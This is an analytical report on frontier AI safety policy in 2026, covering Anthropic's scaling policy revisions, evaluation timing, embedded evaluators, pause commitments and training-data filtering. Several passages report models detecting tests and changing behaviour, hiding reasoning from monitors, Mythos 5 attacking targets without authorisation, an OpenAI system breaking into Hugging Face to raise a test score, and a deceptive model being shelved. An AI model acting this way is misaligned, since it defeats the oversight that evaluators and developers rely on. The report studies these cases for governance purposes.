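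Anthropic now organises its policy around Risk Reports, which describe what its models can do, how they might cause catastrophic harm and how the company limits that risk. Anthropic (2026) announced this change in February 2026, and it publishes the reports every three to six months, according to the news article *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, has been in force since 8 July 2026 and includes rules on the reports' timing and on outside review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request such a review and must approve the reviewers, according to the company's record of changes.

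Unlike a compute interval, a reporting cycle doesn't follow the progress of training. If reports came six months apart, the developer in the example could start training the day after one report and finish before the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) partly addresses this problem. It covers unreleased models and monitoring during training and evaluations, and it describes a review before internal deployment. For the example model, that review would be the important check because it would happen around week 18, regardless of when the next report was due.

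The best comparison of OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's policies is *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It covers version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and version 3.0 of DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, both current at the end of 2025. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development if a model reaches its highest capability threshold, "Critical", even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. This implies testing before training ends, because OpenAI couldn't otherwise know that a model had reached the threshold, but the requirement doesn't set dates for the tests. DeepMind relies on early-warning tests, with an alert level low enough to trigger before a model reaches a dangerous capability.

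METR found that nine of the 12 published frameworks addressed the timing or frequency of tests. Seven of those nine, including Anthropic's, OpenAI's and DeepMind's, also addressed full elicitation of a model's abilities, while Magic's and Naver's did not. The xAI, Cohere and NVIDIA frameworks addressed neither. A company that tests often can still underestimate its model's abilities if it doesn't elicit them properly.

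### Models that recognise a test

All these schedules depend on a model behaving in a test roughly as it would elsewhere. Testers could check this by building tests realistic enough that a model would not recognise them, and by reading the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Both methods have become less dependable in 2026.

In May, AISI used 25 expert interviews to map how oversight of AI systems might get worse (*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*). By December, it also had measurements from testing frontier models before release (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026). *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

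In 96% of runs of one of these tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring whether a model acts on the suspicion that it is being tested, rather than merely considering the possibility. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal signals reviews each transcript, and a judge then scores from 1 to 10 how far awareness of a test shaped what the model did. A score of 6 or higher means that awareness affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored in that range in 43% of transcripts, Opus 5.5 in 36% and Opus 5 in 32%. In the LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that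 these numbers leave out the most useful information, which is how the model's behaviour changed and by how much. The objection seems right, because a regulator who sees the 43% figure still can't tell whether the model behaves slightly worse or much worse in real use than in tests.

Suspecting a test may not always make a model look safer. Mythos 5, an earlier model, was behind AISI's cyber testing incident in July 2026. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. Good behaviour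 from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because the model may be behaving well only for the test.

The written reasoning is also becoming less informative. AISI gave models mathematics problems and measured how hard a problem they could solve without writing any steps. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model had managed only six-minute problems. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still had trouble doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

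Test awareness is harder to track when models write down less of their reasoning. If a future model mentions being tested in only 20% of runs, it may suspect a test less often, or it may just be leaving more of its reasoning unwritten. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less when it tells them that a monitor is watching. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour would take a lot of reasoning or be hard to hide, but it sees no sign that the trend towards less written reasoning will reverse by itself.

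The developers largely agree with this assessment. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google DeepMind and OpenAI both found their latest models harder to monitor than earlier ones. Anthropic's August Risk Report argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but acknowledges as a limitation that they may be aware of being evaluated more often than the company believes.

### Evaluators inside the company

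OpenAI has responded by relying less on staged tests. It also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that search for misbehaviour, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Decoder. A model should be less likely to mistake months of ordinary work for a test. But only the company sees that work, so outsiders have the most difficulty checking the evidence that a model is least able to distort.

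Developers have responded by bringing in outside evaluators. Until recently, these evaluators often saw only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late and too narrow. A model in internal use might tamper with its successor long before anyone outside the company sees it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model, which testing the model alone cannot reveal. Apollo has an interest in the argument because it does this kind of work, but AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) also observes that risks now emerge earlier, during development.

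In September 2026, frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, evaluation and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Anthropic was the first to act, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving such access to a team from METR, which will publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

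METR's six-person team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, 2026). Anthropic can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). This access is much broader than in 2025, when METR reviewed one of Anthropic's risk reports using documents the company chose to share, written answers and interviews with key employees. An evaluator who can search the company's systems doesn't have to know in advance which document to ask for.

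OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside the company for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists what they will examine: whether training rewards models for subverting their developers' control, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone reading the model's reasoning would notice it. Apollo may also publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers will be able to see what its staff could not access.

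Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September. Apollo's own description, which refers to "scoped rules of access", supports the criticism. A team with four months of access could also miss either the start of pretraining or the final tests, because the project in the calendar above lasts six months.

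These arrangements go further on timing than the EU Code, which requires outsiders to take part only in the full assessment. However, embedded staff might not always count as independent under the code. METR's team depends on Anthropic for its desks and computers, which a strict reader could call operational dependence. But the code seems mainly intended to prevent the company from controlling the evaluators' conclusions, and the right to publish matters more for that than who owns the equipment. Access alone also does not make a test good. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, EconoTimes reports.

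Apollo itself warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions. Signatories to the EU Code face some pressure to take such findings into account, because their report to the AI Office must state whether and how outside evaluators influenced the decision to proceed.

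## Risk limits and the decision to stop training

Suppose the tests in week 16 of this calendar show that the new base model can guide a novice through most of the work of growing a dangerous virus. The developer has already paid for 16 weeks of computing, and its engineers expect to start using the model two weeks later. The most demanding duty in the field now requires the developer not to continue unless it can keep the risk below a limit it set before it knew the result.

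### The promise not to continue

The companies that made the Seoul Commitments agreed to define thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate protections. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no protection could keep the risk below its threshold. The promise covers training because it includes the word "develop", so a company that kept training such a model would break the promise even if no customer ever used it.

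Measure 4.2 of the EU Code similarly commits signatories to "only proceed with the development", sale or use of a model if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or a signatory can foresee that they soon will be, the signatory must make them acceptable before proceeding. The measure lists three actions: keep the model off the market or restrict it, add safety or security protections, and repeat the risk assessment.

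These actions don't include halting training. The developer in the example has nothing on the market to restrict, so for now it would have to add protections and test again. It would have a weak case for continuing the training run in the meantime, because the measure's opening sentence makes development itself conditional on acceptable risk. But a ban on all further training would make little sense, since teaching a model to refuse dangerous requests is also training. The most sensible reading is probably that the developer must stop training that makes the model more capable and may continue training that makes it safer. The code doesn't make this distinction, and a single round of post-training often makes a model both more capable and safer.

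### Risk tiers and the safety margin

Measure 4.1 explains how a signatory decides what level of risk is acceptable. For each of the four risks that every signatory must assess, the signatory defines a series of risk tiers based on what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and the model must not yet have reached at least one of them. For other risks, the signatory may use different criteria if tiers don't suit them. The signatory also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far.

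For biological weapons, a company might define the tiers like this:

- **Tier 1:** the model explains published biology about as well as a textbook.
- **Tier 2:** the model helps trained biologists fix failed experiments.
- **Tier 3:** with the model's help, at least 30 in 100 novices complete a difficult laboratory procedure.

Suppose the company treats tier 3 as unacceptable without further protections, and 22 in 100 novices succeed in its study. This result is below the limit, but Measure 4.1 also requires a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that the model improves after the test, that the testers failed to bring out its full ability, and that someone gets around the protections. If the company's past studies came out as much as six points too low, and it expects better tools to add another four, it should plan for 32 successes, which would make the risk unacceptable.

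The code requires the margin to be "appropriate" but doesn't set its size. Anthropic's experience suggests that choosing a size is hard. Its 2023 policy used a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and a dangerous threshold. In October 2024 the company replaced the buffer with informal estimates of how further training would change the test results. According to the record of changes in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the science of evaluation was not mature enough to predict the precise buffer confidently. That is a fair description, but the same uncertainty lets a company under commercial pressure choose a small margin that nobody can easily prove wrong.

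### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy is the best-documented case of a company writing a stopping rule and then removing it. The first version, from September 2023, set out capability levels and the protections each required. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before a model reached the next level. This commitment remained through several revisions, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

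Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in force from 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations are stricter. For example, if a model could significantly help expert-backed teams make chemical or biological weapons far more destructive than the COVID-19 pandemic, the recommendations call for a strong argument that attackers will not become much more likely to cause such harm by misusing or stealing the model. Anthropic promises to work towards the recommendations but "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

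| Date | Version | Rule on stopping |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1.0 | Pause development and deployment if protections are not ready for the next level |
| October 2024 | 2.0 | Keep the promise not to train or deploy without adequate safeguards, but test more flexibly |
| February 2026 | 3.0 | Promise to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors |
| April 2026 | 3.1 | Add that the company may consider pausing in other situations too |
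| July 2026 | 3.4 | Keep these rules, but make the threshold for automated research harder to reach |

Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as current when it last updated its policy page on 2 December 2026.

The July change affects when Anthropic must delay. The company's promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that pass its threshold for automating AI research. In version 3.0 of its policy, a model passed if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) replaced this test with two alternatives. Either the models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI was helping to double the rate of progress the company would expect without it.

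Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate Anthropic observed before AI contributed significantly to the research. Suppose that rate was a ninefold gain a year, from three times more compute and three times better methods. Doubling it means making two years of progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Suppose also that a chip shortage would have cut progress to threefold a year, but AI tools restore it to ninefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress (3 × 3 = 9), which is probably enough to pass the threshold under version 3.1. It isn't enough under version 3.4, because the yearly gain is still ninefold rather than 81-fold.

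Anthropic's reason is that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady overall rate of progress may well stay steady. That is reasonable as a definition of runaway progress but less reasonable as a trigger for caution, because in the example AI would already be responsible for most of the company's progress.

### The clauses on competitors

An appendix to version 3.4 describes three situations in which competitors' behaviour changes what Anthropic must do.

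If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed to get that argument. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is about to, can make that argument, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it can. If a competitor adopts a clearly better protection that Anthropic could copy at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but will not necessarily delay.

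Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay covers the most likely situation, a close race with one careless rival, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and its competitors would not all be careful. The policy's introduction describes this kind of race as likely enough to prepare for. Since April, Anthropic has added that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases that the appendix doesn't cover, but it could keep that promise without pausing.

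The clause about having a lead applies only while Anthropic believes its lead is significant, and every week of delay shortens that lead. If the company were three months ahead and needed six months to solve a safety problem, its obligation would probably end before it had solved the problem. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell whether a situation applies, and will then have to use its judgement.

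### What other companies promised

METR's review of safety frameworks also covers the conditions for halting development. The table compares Anthropic's current rule with four other companies' rules as they stood at the end of 2025.

| Company | When it stops development | How competitors can affect the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (version 3.4) | Delays when it has a clear lead, or when all relevant rivals are careful | The promises depend on competitors |
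| OpenAI (version 2) | Halts at a "Critical" capability until it has specified adequate safeguards | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind (version 3.0) | May put development on hold if available protections are insufficient | Adoption of some measures may depend on whether others adopt them |
| Meta | Stops if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | If other tools already enable the scenario, the model may not count |
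| Microsoft | Pauses if it cannot sufficiently mitigate a risk | Its assessment considers what a model adds to tools that already exist |

Microsoft made the simplest promise and OpenAI the most specific, while DeepMind's use of "may" left it free to carry on. OpenAI's exception let it lower its safeguards because of a rival, but only if it rigorously confirmed the rival's conduct, judged that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announced the change publicly, and stayed more protective than the rival. Outsiders could check at least the announcement.

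Meta's rule had an easily missed exception, because a model "uniquely" enables an attack only if nothing else does. One company's careless release could therefore move another company's model below Meta's highest threshold, even if that model had not changed. Microsoft's comparison with existing tools could have a similar effect. Anthropic's rule also depended on competitors, but Anthropic was unusually open about this.

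### Whether a company should pause alone

The main argument against pausing alone is that the danger to the public comes from all developers together. If a careful company stops and a careless one continues, the careless one sets the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic gives this as the reason for version 3.0. Its chief executive repeated part of the argument in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

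In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley uses rough numbers to illustrate the effect of Anthropic stopping permanently. If the chance of a good outcome is 80% with Anthropic in the lead and 60% with someone else in the lead, stopping permanently would lower that chance by 20 percentage points.

The same numbers give a different answer for a short delay. Suppose a delay has a 10% chance of costing the company its lead, and raises the chance of a good outcome by *x* points if the company keeps it. The new chance is:

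0.9 × (80 + *x*) + 0.1 × 60 = 78 + 0.9*x*

This is higher than 80 when *x* is more than about 2.2. A delay that made the company's own model even slightly safer would be worth the risk. The argument about rivals is therefore much stronger against an indefinite stop than against a pause of a few weeks, but Anthropic's old promise covered both.

The calculation also depends on who makes the estimates. Each company probably believes that it is safer than its rivals. If two companies each put their own chance of a safe outcome at 80% and the other's at 60%, both will continue and have a respectable reason to do so, even if the true figure is 60% for both.

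It is also unclear how far ahead a careful company needs to be. Amodei argues that Anthropic improves the industry by example, because rivals copy its safety practices to compete for staff, but he concedes in a footnote that this works to some extent even for a company that is behind. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) uses this concession against him, arguing that Anthropic pushes others to race by racing to build more advanced AI itself. He considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". On that view, the company could give up some of its lead and keep much of its good influence.

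The main argument for a firm promise to pause is that a limit does not bind a developer that can remove it. Anthropic removed its promise after 29 months, while acknowledging that the situation it feared, in which it paused and others moved ahead without strong protections, had "not yet arisen". If a company can drop a rule because it expects the rule to become burdensome, the rule gives the public little protection when protection would matter most.

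One reply is that the promise was never as firm as it looked. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the change posted on the day it took effect, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. Earlier versions also warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The post expects some readers to be upset because they thought the company was binding itself to the policy. The post is right about the text, but this reply supports the critics as much as it answers them, because Anthropic benefited for more than two years from a promise that many people understood as firmer than it was.

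Limits that a company can remove still have some effect. Anthropic had to publish its reasons for changing the rule and take criticism for them, while a company that quietly continued training would have avoided both. A written limit therefore probably makes careless decisions less likely. It protects much less against company leaders who deliberately decide that the limit no longer serves them.

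The obvious compromise is for a company to promise to slow down as long as its competitors do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two companies does better by continuing, regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that both slow down. If each could verify what the other was doing, each could safely make the conditional promise. Anthropic's second clause is close to this, but it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company is enough to prevent it from applying. In a July letter reported by Fortune (2026), employees of leading AI companies wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

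### Whether the change fits the codes

Anthropic made the Seoul Commitments and signed the EU Code, so dropping the pause raises the question of whether it still complies with both.

The Seoul promise has no exception for competitors. If a model's risks passed Anthropic's threshold and the company continued because a rival was doing the same, it would be developing a model it had promised not to develop. Anthropic has two possible defences, but neither is convincing. It sets its own thresholds, so it could define an intolerable risk as one that outweighs the benefits of staying in the race. But thresholds were meant to be described in advance, which is hard if they move with the competition. It could also rely on the companies' right to change their approach and explain why. The companies reserved that right because the science was developing, though, whereas Anthropic made its change mainly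 because of its rivals' behaviour. Version 3.4 doesn't itself break the Seoul promise, since Anthropic might never continue above a threshold, but the company no longer promises not to.

Anthropic's policy is harder to reconcile with Measure 4.2, which concerns risks "stemming from the model". That phrase most naturally means the model's own risks, regardless of what other companies are doing. A signatory that called a risk acceptable only because a rival's model was equally dangerous would have trouble justifying this to the AI Office. The policy also fits poorly with the requirement for measurable tiers, because it says that Anthropic cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

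However, Anthropic describes the policy as voluntary and states that it will meet stricter legal requirements through separate documents. The company could therefore set a firm limit in the framework it gives to the AI Office and a conditional one in the policy it publishes. That would comply with the code, but the public would see the weaker commitment.

### Pauses in 2026

Companies interrupted training in 2026, mostly after something had gone wrong. In July, an OpenAI system broke into the AI company Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Altman said that the breach forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic then paused training of unreleased models for several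 weeks after two incidents of its own, including the one in which Mythos 5 acted without authorisation. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote that OpenAI had also paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, by contrast, concerned a release. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that the company had shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Journal reported that it showed more deception and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision shows that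 a poor test result can stop a large commercial launch, but it came after OpenAI had trained the model and taken on whatever risks it posed inside the company. OpenAI released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

Anthropic's November delay came earliest in a model's life. Amodei announced on 30 November that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to the passage reproduced by StanislavKrym, Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. The delay was mainly meant to give the company time to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Amodei described it as proactive and not a response to any incident. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic would postpone the run further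 if needed.

Some press coverage made this sound like a delayed launch. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, led with a pause in the general release of new models, while Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, led with a delay in training. Lotz lists launch pauses as a separate measure, so the two accounts probably describe different decisions. A launch pause holds back a model that already exists and that someone could steal or misuse, whereas a company that delays pretraining doesn't yet have the model.

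Six weeks is a meaningful delay if, as Amodei writes, leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic probably lost less time than that. It continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), which reposts a TechCrunch report. But the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, which could slow it down for longer than the delay itself.

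Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, asked whether the delay was real or just a natural gap between training runs, when the chips would have gone to post-training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake delay after such a public statement. But an employee would need to know the original schedule to do so, and might not want to challenge the chief executive of a newly listed company. The METR team working inside Anthropic could answer the question more reliably by comparing the company's computing plans from before and after the decision.

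No condition in Anthropic's policy seems to have required this delay. The delay is evidence that a company can slow down without a binding rule, which gives some support to Anthropic's case for flexibility. But Anthropic alone decided when the delay would start, how long it would last and what would count as enough improvement. A company with weaker finances or a closer rival might have made a different choice under the same policy.

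### Proposals for shared limits

If the main problem with a pause is that rivals carry on, companies could agree on a common limit. OpenAI proposed one in November. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), Altman and Brockman want companies to agree to limit how far AI may exceed human abilities, with safeguards required before each increase. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already suggested a way to measure this gap.

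His measure is perplexity, which describes how well a pretrained model predicts the next word fragment in text it has not seen. Researchers usually report its logarithm, called the loss. A lower loss means better prediction. OpenAI measures the loss on its own unpublished code. The Rupture Brief gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and reports that models began to solve open mathematical problems at about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, these losses correspond to perplexities of 2.7 and 2.1. A perplexity of 2.7 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely fragments.

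Pachocki expects further major new abilities to appear at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70. In a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he proposes that developers agree not to cross a first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

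A limit on loss has an advantage over a compute threshold because loss reflects better training methods as well as more computing power. A developer can also check the loss continuously during pretraining and stop the run at the limit, without designing a special test for each danger.

Comparing companies is much harder. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more fragments per word, which makes their loss per fragment look lower. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total loss of 120. If the first divides the passage into 150 fragments and the second into 200, their losses per fragment are 0.8 and 0.6, so only the second appears to have crossed a limit of 0.7. Companies could fix this by measuring loss per character, but they would also need to use the same test text. A company that tests on its own private code could stay on the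 permitted side of a limit by choosing code that is harder to predict.

Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December with his company's own figures and a more basic objection, that perplexity measures pretraining and misses what comes afterwards. The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, yet score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. The difference comes from later training. Kaplan argues that if companies capped pretraining alone, they would do more reinforcement learning instead, which "may be a more dangerous path". The objection seems decisive against using perplexity as the only measure, but it matters less for the full proposal, because Pachocki suggested combining perplexity with other measurements.

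Neither of OpenAI's essays provides for outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief, while Kaplan's reply includes evaluators working inside the companies. A shared limit is unlikely to hold without such checks, because a company that suspected its rivals of cheating would still have the same reason to continue.

Amodei's proposal relies more on law. He wants to give government agencies the power to block the training or release of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. He also proposes a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI. For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones. Anthropic will voluntarily try a 14-day version for each model that "advances the frontier". Lotz reports that the wait begins after training, so it may not cover the period when a company's engineers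 use an unfinished model. In the six-month calendar, they would start using it in week 18.

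## Safety measures in training data and training methods

A developer that finds an unacceptable risk has to add protections before it continues. It can build some of them into the model by choosing which data to use in pretraining and which behaviour to reward afterwards. It also has to keep outsiders and its own employees from corrupting the data or the rewards.

### What the codes ask for

Measure 5.1 of the EU Code requires "appropriate" safety mitigations and gives eight examples, without requiring any particular one. Three directly concern training: filtering and cleaning the training data, fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests, and using newer techniques such as making the model's written reasoning transparent. Most of the others, such as filtering the model's answers or giving vetted users access first, take effect once people are using the model.

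The code's example of data to remove is "unfaithful chain-of-thought traces", which are written reasoning that doesn't reflect how a model reached its answer. A model trained on many of these might learn to write explanations unrelated to what it is doing, which would mislead staff who monitor its reasoning. Developers can therefore filter training data to prevent unwanted behavior as well as dangerous knowledge.

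Measure 5.1 also requires mitigations to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure". Samwald and colleagues give two examples of such pressure: jailbreaking, in which a user words a request to get around a refusal, and fine-tuning attacks, in which someone trains the refusals away. How robust the mitigations need to be depends partly on how the developer releases the model. Someone who uses a model through a website can usually only try to jailbreak it, while someone who downloads the weights can retrain it, so refusal training that is adequate for a website release could be nearly worthless if the weights are released.

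The Hiroshima Code is much less specific. In the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Action 11 encourages organisations to manage the quality of their training data, mainly to reduce harmful bias. It also suggests privacy-preserving training, as well as testing and fine-tuning to stop models from revealing confidential data. Action 1 calls for traceable datasets, processes and decisions, and up-to-date technical documentation. Neither action specifically calls for removing dangerous knowledge or checking for tampering.

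### Filtering out dangerous knowledge

The most detailed public evidence on filtering comes from outside the large AI companies. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), from AISI, the University of Oxford and the research group EleutherAI, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They trained some on ordinary text and others on text without material on dual-use biology, which can aid both medicine and weapons programmes.

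The filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for words on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them. This cleared about 92% of the pretraining documents with very little compute. A small language model, trained partly on examples labelled by experts, can then score the remaining documents and reject the most worrying ones. Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, and the small model used less than 1% of the compute that training did. That share should fall for larger models, because scoring a document takes the same compute whatever the size of the model being trained. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

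The filtered models knew much less about the target topics and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. When the researchers then tried to teach them the missing material, the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text. Attackers could consistently undo earlier safeguards, added after pretraining, within several hundred steps. The difference makes sense because removing a refusal recovers knowledge the model already has, but an attacker has to teach a filtered model what it lacks.

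However, these models are small. By the formula used earlier, training each one took about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP (6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 550 billion tokens), roughly 1/440 of the EU threshold. A much larger model might be able to infer some of the missing biology from the remaining data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) offers some evidence against this. It found that removing viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion parameters affected the larger models more, and didn't harm performance on other proteins. But those models learn from protein sequences, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot trained on most of the internet.

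Filtering also doesn't help much if someone gives the model the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous material supplied with a question, for example by a search tool. Adding circuit breaking, a post-training safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful material, reduced this problem. But none of the defences they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with supplied documents.

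Companies have disclosed less about their own filtering. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic that used a classifier to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then trained new models on the remaining data. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to the random baseline, while the models kept their beneficial capabilities. For example, on a test where guessing scores 25%, a model that had scored 55% would score 45%, losing a third of its 30-point lead over guessing. That reduction is useful, but the model's score would still be well above guessing. The experiment doesn't establish how Anthropic filters data for the models it sells.

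Timing also makes filtering difficult. The developer in the six-month calendar learns in week 16 that its base model can help a novice grow a dangerous virus. It cannot remove the effect of documents already used in training without repeating pretraining, which would take another 16 weeks. To avoid that, it would have had to decide to filter before week 0, based on a forecast.

A broad filter could also make a model less useful to vaccine researchers. The EU Code's recitals encourage methods that reduce biological risk "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but accept that this precision takes more work.

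### Training a model to behave well

Post-training, which includes alignment training, comes after pretraining and can be repeated, so developers can more easily use it to respond to a test result. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish the principles they train their models to follow, Anthropic in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec.

The EU Code requires signatories to include a similar document in the report they send to the AI Office before release. They must state which principles the model should follow, how it should rank them when they conflict, and which topics it should refuse to discuss. They must also provide the system prompt, which is the set of instructions the model receives before a user writes anything. The AI Office can learn from this what the developer intended, but it needs the test results to judge how far the training succeeded.

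The report must also describe the limitations of each safety mitigation. The code's example is that training on examples of bad behaviour may make later bad behaviour harder to identify. For instance, a developer might penalise a model whenever its written reasoning mentions cheating on a task. The model could learn to stop cheating or to cheat without mentioning it, and both outcomes would look like progress if only the reasoning were monitored. Two of the code's example mitigations, changing a model's behaviour and keeping its reasoning transparent, can therefore conflict.

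A more basic weakness of refusal training is that a small amount of further training can bring the old behaviour back. This is because fine-tuning typically adds a minimal "wrapper" to a model's underlying abilities and rarely alters them, according to earlier research quoted by O'Brien and colleagues.

### Poisoned training data

Someone who tampers with training data can undermine a developer's choices about data and training. Appendix 4.4 of the EU Code tells signatories to reduce the risk of sabotage by "checking training data for indications of tampering". The appendix deals with insider threats, but the check would also have to detect pages that outsiders plant on the web.

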